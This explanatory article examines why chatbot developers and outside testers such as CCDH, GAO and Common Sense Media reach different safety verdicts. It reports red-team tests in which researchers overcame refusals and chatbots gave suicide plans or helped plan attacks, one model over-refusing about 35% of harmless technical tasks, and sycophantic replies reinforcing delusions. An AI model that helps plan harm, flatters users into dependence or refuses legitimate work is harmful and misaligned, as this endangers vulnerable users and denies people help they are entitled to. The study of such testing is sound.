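# Why AI Developers and Outside Critics Disagree About Chatbot Safety

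## What a chatbot safety claim says

An AI chatbot is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. The best-known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, Claude from Anthropic and Grok from SpaceXAI. People use them to write code, draft letters, do homework and talk through their troubles. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, cites Pew surveys showing that about half of American adults and 64% of American teenagers use chatbots.

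Companies that make chatbots test them before release and publish the results, generally concluding that the product is safe enough to offer. Outside testers often report serious failures in the same chatbots. In October 2026 the American advocacy group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version for under-18s, an "Unacceptable Risk". OpenAI replied that the group's testing did not reflect how the safeguards work in practice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). Other critics think the companies exaggerate how dangerous their products are. Much of the disagreement arises because people measure different things but use the word "safe" for all of them.

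### The model and the product

Every chatbot contains a large language model, a mathematical network that a company has trained on enormous quantities of text to produce plausible text in answer to a prompt (whatever the user enters). The model generates its replies by calculating probabilities, and JCOTS notes that even its developers do not know in advance how it will answer. Testers therefore have to send it prompts, examine the replies and tally the results, because nobody can certify a chatbot by reading its code.

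A *model* is the trained network alone. A *product* is what a person uses, which includes the model, the company's standing instructions to it (the "system prompt"), filters, account settings, alerts and the interface. The *developer* is the company that trains the model and runs or licenses the product. One model can be used in several products. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same network, but Mythos has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic restricts it to vetted organisations and some business customers (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026).

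A *safeguard* is any measure meant to prevent harm. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's account of how it prepared its GPT-6 Astra model for release, describes three layers of safeguards. The first is trained refusal: the developer trains the model to decline certain requests or steer them somewhere safer. This safeguard is part of the model, so it is present wherever the model is used. The second layer is filters, usually called classifiers, which are separate programs that read the prompt or the reply and can block it. The third is monitoring after release. Automated systems and staff check real use for signs of abuse and act on what they find, sometimes late. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, got four chatbots to help plan hypothetical attacks. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had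 ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

Developers set out in a written policy what the model should refuse. OpenAI publishes a behaviour policy called the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. A separate usage policy states what customers may not do.

### Tests and testers

The cheapest way to test a chatbot is a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a fixed scoring rule that testers can use to compare many models. Because this quickly produces thousands of replies, testers often use a *judge model*, a second language model, to grade them. OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* describes an automatic grader that checks whether a reply was unsafe under OpenAI's own policy and whether the model refused a harmless request, a mistake developers call over-refusal.

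In *red-teaming*, which is less orderly, a person or an automated attacker deliberately tries to make the system fail in order to find its weaknesses, perhaps by dressing a request up as fiction or spreading it over many messages. A trick that gets past the safeguards is called a *jailbreak*. *Elicitation* is the broader term for a tester's efforts to bring out what a model can do or will say. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described benchmarks and red-teaming as common practice among commercial developers, who acknowledged in their own documents that their models could still make mistakes and remained vulnerable to attack.

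Developers report the results in a *system card*, a document they release with each model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes a card of more than 200 pages as typical.

Developers run most of the tests reported in their system cards. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. Developers also hire specialist firms. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours attacking Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards and completed one of the set tasks, while 10a Labs spent around 16 hours and completed none. The public learns of this work from a few lines in Anthropic's card. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan, which also tests for developers, has begun to publish its own risk tracker and says that it pays for the public assessments itself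 and controls the conclusions.

An *outside tester* is anyone who tests a chatbot without working for its developer. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute examine powerful models for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic's card includes some of the institute's findings on Opus 5. GAO publishes its audits, though in the attack-planning test it withheld the prompts and did not disclose which chatbot produced which result. Academics publish papers and benchmarks, ideally with enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. Advocacy groups tend to publish a rating, a selection of alarming conversations and a list of demands. Journalists publish stories and often test with a partner. NDTV's *Major AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan School Shootings, Bombings* recounts how CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers plotting violence and reported that eight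 of ten chatbots were typically willing to help. Academics also work with advocates, and *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025) describes four months of joint testing by a Stanford laboratory and Common Sense Media.

These testers have very different *access levels*. At the lowest level, a tester has only the public product, as advocates and journalists usually do. At the highest, a tester has internal logs, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and staff who can answer questions.

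### Six things that "99% safe" leaves open

Suppose a developer announces that "the chatbot responds safely 99% of the time". The *failure rate*, meaning the share of tested responses that the scorer counts as unsafe, is then 1%. The LessWrong review *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety* highlights a similar figure from Anthropic, which reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded safely to 99.78% of requests that broke the company's rules. A claim like the first one doesn't specify which product and version was tested, which prompts it received, how hard the tester tried to get unsafe responses, what counted as safe, what to compare the number with, or how often such prompts occur in real use.

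The same model can get very different safety scores in different products. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model behaved appropriately in 69% of conversations through the API (the direct connection that other companies use to build on a model) with no system prompt, and in 90% on claude.ai, Anthropic's own consumer product. The margins of error are wide, at nine points either way on each figure, but the model was the same and the main difference was a page of instructions. Results can also depend on the model version. Google responded to the GAO report by pointing out that the auditors had tested earlier models. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals, a result that GAO did not independently verify.

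Developers and critics can even disagree about which settings were active on a test account. Common Sense Media's researchers linked each teenage test account to a parent's account before they began chatting, then found that the parent rarely received alerts. OpenAI objects that the linking takes several hours to take effect, according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). If OpenAI is right, the delay would explain the missing alerts, but it is harder to see how it would explain the conversations in which the chatbot never suggested professional help.

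The choice of prompts can matter just as much. On single messages about suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 on claude.ai gave a harmless reply 100% of the time, compared with the 90% for whole conversations. (Anthropic scores the two tests by different rules, so not all of the gap comes from length.) The Stanford and Common Sense Media testers saw the same pattern in all four chatbots they tried, with decent answers in brief exchanges and much worse ones as the conversation went on, according to Futurism's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*. A very high score may also mean that the test has become too easy. The LessWrong reviewer called the test behind the 99.78% "saturated", meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish good models from better ones. OpenAI instead builds tests from cases that its existing models were getting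 wrong. The same chatbot could score 99% on an old test and far lower on one of these.

Effort is the easiest of the six to overlook. Within 12 hours of testing, all four chatbots in the GAO test had supplied material that the auditors thought could assist an attack, even though they had refused some of the requests at first. A benchmark that sends each prompt once would have scored those early refusals as successes. But a persistent user keeps trying, and a small chance of failure on each attempt adds up over many attempts.

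Testers also have to decide what "safe" means. In Anthropic's single-message tests, a reply is harmless if it does not facilitate the harm the user asked for. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a reply is safe if OpenAI's own policies do not disallow it. Common Sense Media's testers also checked whether the chatbot offered crisis resources and whether a parent got an alert, and they objected when it behaved like a friend. When a tester told ChatGPT that her other friends thought she talked to it too much, its answer included "You don't have to stop talking to me." That reply would pass a test for dangerous instructions but fail one for emotional dependence. Academic researchers use the word even more loosely. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys research in which "safety" covers toxic language, bias, truthfulness and resistance to attack. Under any definition,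 the person or model judging the replies will get some of them wrong.

A figure like 99% also has to be compared with something, such as last year's model, a search engine or a school counsellor. For the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons, the usual measure is *uplift*, or how much more a person can do with the chatbot than with the other means available. Developers do not agree on what those other means are. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, quotes their definitions. OpenAI's baseline is the set of tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. Microsoft puts a model in its lowest risk class if it only provides information that is already public. A model could provide serious help by one of these standards and very little by another.

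The last gap is *prevalence*, the share of real conversations in which a given situation or harm occurs. Benchmark scores don't measure it. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its error rates are "not representative of average production traffic" because it chose the prompts for their difficulty. This caution applies equally to outside tests that cover only teenagers in crisis. A 1% failure rate is a smaller problem on rare prompts than on common ones, although on a service with enough users even a rare failure affects many people.

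### How both testers can be right

Two honest testers can look at the same conversations and publish different numbers. Suppose a chatbot gives twenty replies in each of ten conversations, and two of the conversations contain one bad reply each. A tester who counts safe replies reports 99% (198 of 200), while one who counts conversations with no bad replies reports 80% (eight of ten). For its simulated mental-health conversations, OpenAI reports the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with policy, while Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout.

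Outside critics complained that one product, Claude Fable 5, was too cautious. On Anthropic's benchmark of harmless but sensitive requests, the model refused 0.01% of the time through the API. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, evaluators who ran Agents' Last Exam, a test made of long tasks with checkable results, reported that it refused about 35% of the tasks. Filters had mistaken science questions for cybersecurity or biology requests and passed the work to an older model. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no such handover in more than 95% of sessions. These figures could all be correct, because they measure different things. Anthropic says its benchmark leaves out the real-time safeguards that run in production, so the 0.01% describes only the model. The 35%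 describes the product on an unusually technical set of tasks, and the session figure describes the product in everyday use.

The disagreement runs in both directions. Common Sense Media and the Center for Countering Digital Hate find chatbots less safe than their developers claim. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, found Fable's filters "quite sensitive" and said they could frustrate users. Other critics argue more broadly that developers exaggerate how dangerous their models would be if misused, since a determined person could find much the same material without a chatbot. Developers sometimes use that argument in their own defense. Anthropic responded to the GAO report by questioning whether the test had shown any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the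 scope of its investigation.

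## Why developers trust their own assessments

Developers defend their assessments mainly by arguing that they know far more about their products than outside testers do. Testers see only the conversations they start, while the developer holds the logs of all its users. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people now use ChatGPT each week. From its logs, a developer can estimate how often people raise a dangerous subject and compare how two versions of the model replied. It can also study how use relates to people's lives. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) studied about 2,000 Claude users and found that how people approached AI tended to track their wellbeing more closely than how much they used Claude did. An outside psychologist could survey the same people but wouldn't have the company's records of how they used the chatbot.

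Developers can also test all their safeguards together. Outsiders who test through the API miss much of what the consumer app adds to the model, and even those who use the app can be wrong about which model they are talking to. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that switches individual sensitive messages in a chat to a different model, according to a statement by Nick Turley, its head of ChatGPT, that Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. A tester who thought she was examining GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, might have been reading GPT-5's replies. Other safeguards depend on a user's history. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on worrying statements from a user's earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can consult when a later request looks innocent by itself. A tester who opens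 a new account and holds one conversation never triggers this system.

The effect of the extra layers is less clear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, special access to compare the apps with the APIs. Transluce reported in August 2026 that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. At least for mental-health conversations, testing through the API seems to miss less than developers suggest.

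The developers' argument about versions is stronger, because only they know for certain which version was live on a given day. OpenAI replaced the August 15, 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model seven weeks later, on October 3. A researcher who tested the August version and took two months to write up the results would have described a model that ChatGPT no longer used by default.

Large developers can also recruit more specialists than most outsiders can. OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. For MentalHealthBench, a benchmark it released in September 2026, two specialists independently wrote scoring criteria for each of 1,215 invented conversations and a third reviewed them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*.

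Finally, some tests are dangerous to publish, because a collection of prompts that reliably produced instructions for self-harm would help anyone looking for such instructions. A developer can run the prompts, retrain the model and release only the score. Privacy is another reason to keep evidence in-house, since the most informative conversations are often the most intimate. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic helped Transluce make its simulated users more realistic by scanning real chats and passing on anonymised patterns instead of the conversations.

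### Complaints about outside tests

Developers complain that outsiders use contrived prompts. A tester playing a suicidal teenager decides what the teenager will say and how quickly the conversation will escalate, and real teenagers may behave differently. Transluce's researchers evidently took this problem seriously, since they used data on real conversations to improve their simulated users. But developers also use contrived prompts, as OpenAI does in its own hard tests.

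Developers also complain that outside results go out of date, as Google said of the GAO audit. Several of the most serious reports of harm concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Even a correct finding about GPT-4o may give a parent little information about today's ChatGPT.

Small samples make rare failures hard to measure. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one conversation out of every 1,000. A tester who holds 100 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If the tester sees one, the measured rate will be 1%, which is ten times too high. A developer with millions of conversations doesn't have this problem. Small samples can still be convincing when nearly everything in them fails. Common Sense Media used little more than a dozen accounts to test ChatGPT for Teens and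 said that none produced timely alerts to parents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. If the alerts normally worked nine times out of ten, a dozen properly linked accounts would almost never all fail to produce them, so OpenAI's objection has to be about how the testers set up the accounts.

Outside tests also tend to lack a baseline, which was Anthropic's complaint about GAO. In mental health, the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a government study in which 18.1% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2023, and 40% of those received no treatment. A count of bad replies doesn't show whether these untreated teenagers would be better off without the chatbot, and neither does their lack of treatment.

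### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which uses the company's own data to estimate how common psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot are in ChatGPT conversations. It also estimates how much less often the October model gave replies that fell short of the company's written guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies. OpenAI published further test scores the same day in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

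| Measure | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in substandard replies in real use, from the August model | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies as rated by clinicians, from GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated score on hard test conversations, August to October | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

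The 0.15% figure for suicide covers users whose conversations contained explicit signs of possible planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that 0.07% came to 560,000 people. By the same arithmetic, 0.15% is 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once.

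OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change these estimates significantly. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches 80% of those messages while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. Out of a million messages, it will flag 80 of the 100 real cases and about 1,000 harmless ones. More than nine in ten flags are false, and the total number of flags is almost eleven times the number of real cases. OpenAI acknowledged that it tolerates some false alarms to catch more real cases, but it did not publish its error rates or explain how it corrected for them.

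More than 170 clinicians contributed. Some wrote ideal replies, while others rated or analysed the model's replies or advised on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 replies from the new model and earlier ones. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so the clinicians got roughly 40% to 55% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. (If most of the replies were clearly good, agreement by chance would be higher and the result less impressive.)

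All three kinds of measurement show improvement, but by very different amounts. For psychosis and mania, failures on the automated tests fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%. OpenAI estimates a 65% drop in real use, and the clinicians' ratings show a 39% drop. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, so their figure doesn't contradict the others. The automated scores probably overstate the improvement, because OpenAI built the new psychosis and emotional-reliance tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model that failed just as often, but on different cases, would still have scored higher.

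To its credit, OpenAI also published results that were slightly worse. The October model scored 92.5% on extremist content, down from 93.3%, and its rate of false answers on a test of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%.

### What OpenAI has published since

In its main updates of 2026, OpenAI released several more test results but no new estimate of how many users are in trouble. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced new tests that simulate long conversations but gave no scores. In May, OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, were 39% and 52%, respectively.

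OpenAI reported these gains without the starting or final rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 10% to 15%. In the October 2025 post, OpenAI claimed over 95% reliability in long conversations. A score of 95% can't rise by half, so OpenAI must have used a harder test or a different scoring method in May.

The most recent result is easier to interpret. In October 2026, OpenAI said its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends, which cited the Wall Street Journal. MentalHealthBench covers everyday worries as well as emergencies, but OpenAI's researchers caution that its mix of topics doesn't match what people bring to ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the 0.07% and 0.15% rates have changed. If the 0.07% rate had stayed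 the same, growth in users alone would have raised the number of people showing signs of psychosis or mania to about 700,000 a week.

### Steven Adler's reply

Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, responded within days in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental-health problems and would allow erotica for verified adults. Adler wanted proof that the problems had been mitigated. He considered the new statistics a small step forward but objected that OpenAI had left out earlier figures, so the public couldn't tell whether the problems had lessened. He proposed regular reports, perhaps quarterly, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish on other safety problems.

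Adler's main reason for doubt was that OpenAI hadn't tested a version of ChatGPT for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. That version, which OpenAI released and then withdrew in spring 2025, reinforced users' delusions. The company later admitted that it hadn't run the test, which Adler says costs less than $10 in computing. OpenAI missed a known problem despite having the data, staff and money to check for it.

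Adler's experience also supports part of the developers' case. In 2021 he discovered that players of a role-playing game built on OpenAI's technology were having sexual conversations with it, some involving children. One analysis found that more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly lewd. An outsider testing the game could have found disturbing examples but would have struggled to estimate that percentage. Adler doesn't deny that developers know more, but he wants them to publish what they know often enough for others to follow it.

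Three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), complained that OpenAI had given too little detail about how it produced the numbers and had not explained why it chose these three categories and left out others, such as substance abuse. They also questioned how independent the clinicians were and whether the clinicians could influence decisions that affected revenue. They pointed to OpenAI's warning that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. The warning is reasonable, because better methods do change the results, but a lack of comparability would undermine the regular reports that Adler wants. OpenAI could avoid this problem by publishing each new estimate under both the old method and the new one.

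### What a reader can check

Readers can at least compare OpenAI's two documents. The automated scores for psychosis and emotional reliance match, apart from rounding, but the self-harm scores differ. The post reports a rise from 77% to 91%, while the addendum reports a rise from 87% to 93% on one test and from 81% to 89% on another. OpenAI may have used different test sets or scoring rules, but it didn't explain the difference.

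Outside researchers have also found that newer models behave better. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants from eight developers. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. Transluce published the transcripts and scores. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London also found that GPT-5.2 was much safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends. These studies make OpenAI's claim of progress credible, though they can't confirm that bad replies fell by 65% in real use.

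Readers have to trust OpenAI for that 65%, the prevalence estimates and the clinicians' ratings. The October 2025 documents include two sample exchanges but not the full test set or the guides that define a bad reply. Anyone can rerun MentalHealthBench, but OpenAI wrote the conversations and used its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge model.

The figures that depend most on inside knowledge are the hardest for anyone else to verify. In October 2026, in its first report on teenage use, OpenAI said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch. Outside testers could not have produced those numbers and cannot check them. Developers are well placed to know how people use their chatbots, but others have little reason to rely on their figures until someone independent can examine the records.

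## Why outside testers do not take developers' word

A company can know its product well and still judge it unfairly. A developer that tests its own chatbot picks the prompts, decides what counts as a safe reply and chooses which results to publish. It also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because a bad enough result could delay a product it wants to sell. Imran Ahmed runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches and campaigns against online hate and disinformation. After OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, he argued that without oversight AI companies would keep trading safety for engagement, as Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT.

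A company's published safety results can mislead readers even if nobody lies. The company can leave out a test that might delay a release, as OpenAI did with sycophancy in 2025, and someone who reads only the published results will have trouble noticing that the test is missing.

Outside testers also like to check a company's promises on an ordinary account, because that is the product users get. A parent who turns on alerts wants to know whether one will arrive, which a system card or benchmark score doesn't show. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, Torney and Radesky welcomed the idea of a separate mode for minors but asked for evidence that its protections worked (*What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*). Common Sense Media, which published their article, then tested the product. Tom Seigel, who directs the group's Youth AI Safety Institute, said it fell short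 even of "ChatGPT's own claims", according to IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026).

Averages matter less when a single reply could contribute to a death. Seigel said that ChatGPT should offer crisis resources in "100% of the cases" that call for them. Even 99% compliance with OpenAI's policies might not be enough. If each of the roughly 1.2 million weekly users in OpenAI's 2025 suicide estimate received one relevant reply, and 1% of those replies broke the policies, ChatGPT would give 12,000 bad replies a week. The true number could be lower, because OpenAI measured its 99% on simulated conversations that may be harder than real ones. It could also be higher, because people in trouble rarely send just one message. Many of the bad replies would be clumsy rather than dangerous.

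No chatbot can literally meet the demand for zero failures, because a model that works by calculating probabilities will sometimes produce a bad reply. A company could get closer by blocking all discussion of suicide, but that would turn away people who came to talk. The demand makes more sense as an argument for backups, such as alerts to parents, that still work when a reply goes wrong.

### Asking ChatGPT as a 13-year-old

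The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) examined how ChatGPT responded to teenagers who asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The researchers opened three free accounts, each for an invented 13-year-old in the United States. One was depressed, another was fixated on losing weight, and the third, a boy called Brad, wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. ChatGPT asked for a date of birth but not for proof of age or parental consent.

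For each teenager, the researchers wrote 20 prompts and then recorded a conversation of up to two hours with GPT-4o. They departed from the script when ChatGPT offered to continue in a direction they thought might produce new harmful content. ChatGPT refused some requests at first, but the researchers sometimes overcame the refusals. They counted an answer as harmful if it "could result in injury or unsafe behavior". By that rule, 45 of the 60 prompts drew a harmful answer.

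The earliest harmful answers on CCDH's list came within two minutes of registration in the self-harm and drugs conversations, and within 20 minutes in the eating disorder conversation. The most serious answers took longer, with ChatGPT producing a suicide plan after 65 minutes and suicide notes after 72. In its introduction, CCDH describes all of this as happening "within minutes", which makes the worst results sound easier to get than they were, although an hour is not a long time for a teenager to spend on a phone.

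A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so three conversations can't show how often it fails. The researchers therefore sent each of the 60 prompts to GPT-4o 20 times through the API and labelled all 1,200 replies by hand. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. The researchers judged 638 replies (53%) harmful. The rate was 66% for eating disorders, 50% for drugs and alcohol, and 44% for suicide and self-harm. Nearly half of the harmful replies also suggested a way to continue the conversation.

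According to the appendix, the harmful replies behind the 53% figure all came from 36 of the 60 prompts. The other 24 produced none in 20 attempts each through the API. The 36 prompts that did produced 638 harmful replies in 720 attempts, a failure rate of 89%. This supports CCDH's claim that the failures are reproducible, because a teenager who sent one of those 36 prompts would very probably get a harmful answer, at least by CCDH's definition.

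But it also means that the overall percentage depends heavily on which prompts the researchers wrote. If they had replaced ten of the 24 safe prompts with ten like the others, the rate would have risen from 53% to about 68%. The study is closer to a sample of 60 prompts than to one of 1,200 replies. Even if they had chosen the 60 at random from what teenagers ask, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, compared with about three for 1,200 independent replies.

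The 1,200 replies also came through the API rather than the teenage accounts, and only one of the 60 prompts includes an age. The 53% therefore mostly shows how GPT-4o answered users whose age was not given, which is a weaker finding than one about replies to known 13-year-olds. CCDH responds that the consumer product did worse, with harmful answers to 75% of the prompts compared with 60% through the API. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers could build up context and respond to refusals in the live conversations. Still, it doesn't support the idea that the API made ChatGPT look worse than it was.

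OpenAI replied that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and responds to sensitive situations, and that conversations can begin harmlessly and then shift. It didn't directly address the findings, according to *Teenagers are turning to ChatGPT for advice*, an Associated Press story in The Independent. The AP's reporters reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. They confirmed that ChatGPT gave detailed, personal plans for drug use, extreme dieting and self-harm, but noted that it often gave warnings and crisis hotline numbers. CCDH recorded the warnings but could still count an answer that included one as harmful.

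The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) later tried OpenAI's procedure for reporting harmful content. OpenAI answered almost none of the reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Staff may have acted on some without replying, but a user who reported a dangerous answer would have no way of knowing.

### Later versions of ChatGPT

Developers often answer studies like this one by pointing to a newer model. CCDH tested one such model, GPT-5, in ChatGPT and claimed in October 2025 that it gave significantly more harmful responses than GPT-4o had, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). CCDH blamed "safe completion", OpenAI's new approach of giving as much of an answer as it considers safe, where older models would have refused.

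This seems to conflict with Transluce's finding that the newest models reinforce delusions far less often than GPT-4o did. Both could be right, since Transluce was looking at a different kind of failure. A partial answer to a question about dieting may satisfy OpenAI's policy and still count as harmful under CCDH's rule. CCDH also published its result only 11 days after OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, so it may have tested the model that OpenAI withdrew.

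By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was promising parental alerts, stronger safeguards on suicide and self-harm, and "age-appropriate" behaviour that would make teenagers less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. CCDH tested these promises for *Safety Not Found*, which it published in November. It judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children harmful, rising to 82% when the researchers used simple workarounds, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). ChatGPT wrote a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old, and in almost all cases it failed to alert a parent. (The article calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm, but credits it with *Fake Friend*.)

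The drop from 53% in 2025 to 41% in the new study may not mean that ChatGPT has improved. Newsroom America doesn't give the new study's number of prompts, account settings or scoring rule, or any reply from OpenAI, so comparing the two figures would be guesswork. The missing alerts are also hard to interpret, because it is unclear whether CCDH's testers waited out the three-hour delay that OpenAI says follows the linking of accounts.

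The increase from 41% to 82% is more informative because both figures come from the same study. If the researchers used the same prompts each time, their workarounds turned about 70% of the initially safe responses into harmful ones. In that case, most of ChatGPT's refusals would stop only teenagers who gave up after being refused once.

### The same violent scenarios on ten chatbots

A study of one chatbot can't show whether its failures are unavoidable. CCDH's investigation with CNN, published in March 2026, is more useful because it used the same scenarios to test ten products. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika between November and December 2025.

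The 18 scenarios, nine set in the United States and nine in Ireland, included school shootings, stabbings, assassinations and bombings. According to The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel*, the invented boys showed clear signs of mental distress, then asked about past attacks, targets and weapons. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the researchers also wrote clues into the prompts, such as racist remarks or the vocabulary of "incels" (men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners). Many of the questions would look ordinary without the clues. A request for a school map, for example, is alarming only if the person asking has just shown an interest in school violence.

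The researchers scored whether the chatbot helped or refused, and whether it discouraged the user by recognising the violent intent and warning of the safety, moral or legal consequences, according to Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes*. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that on the American accounts, the chatbots helped 76% of the time and refused 20% of the time. Across both countries, they discouraged the user in only 12% of cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. That title quotes the end of DeepSeek's advice on rifles.

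Results varied widely between chatbots. Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses, Meta AI in 97% and ChatGPT in 61%. Claude and My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. Character.AI actively encouraged violence in seven cases, although the researchers were talking to a fictional character, a sorcerer from a Japanese comic. The company replied that its conversations are fictional and it displays prominent disclaimers, according to The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence*.

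These differences are CCDH's best evidence. If the prompts had been impossibly hard, every chatbot should have done badly, but Claude didn't. Ahmed concluded that "this risk is entirely preventable" and that companies lacked the will to put safety before speed and profit, according to Malay Mail's *'Happy shooting!'* (2026). The comparison supports a weaker claim, that several companies could have done much better with the technology of the time. Claude still failed to discourage the user in about a quarter of its responses, so it doesn't meet the standard CCDH set in *Safety Not Found*, which said the stakes were too high for safeguards "to fail even once". Developers also have to avoid turning away people with innocent questions, and the results can't show how often Claude does that because every scenario involved violence.

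CCDH also qualified its praise of Claude. According to NDTV, it said it didn't know how Claude would perform if tested again, because Anthropic had since dropped a longstanding safety pledge.

Meta replied that it had fixed the problem and was improving its AI's understanding of context and intent "even when the prompts themselves appear benign", which comes close to accepting CCDH's point. Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's answers. OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model. The Irish Examiner quotes no specific flaw from OpenAI, whose criticism would be more convincing if it had named one.

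Google made the most specific defence. It said that CCDH had tested an older model and that, in its own review, the current one responded appropriately to the "vast majority" of the prompts and provided nothing "actionable" beyond what a library or the open web would. Outside tests often cover older models, but Google's review is another in-house result that nobody else can check. The public availability of the information also doesn't fully answer the objection, because a librarian who had just heard a boy talk about attacking his school would probably not help him find a map of it, even a public one.

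### Prompts chosen to provoke failure

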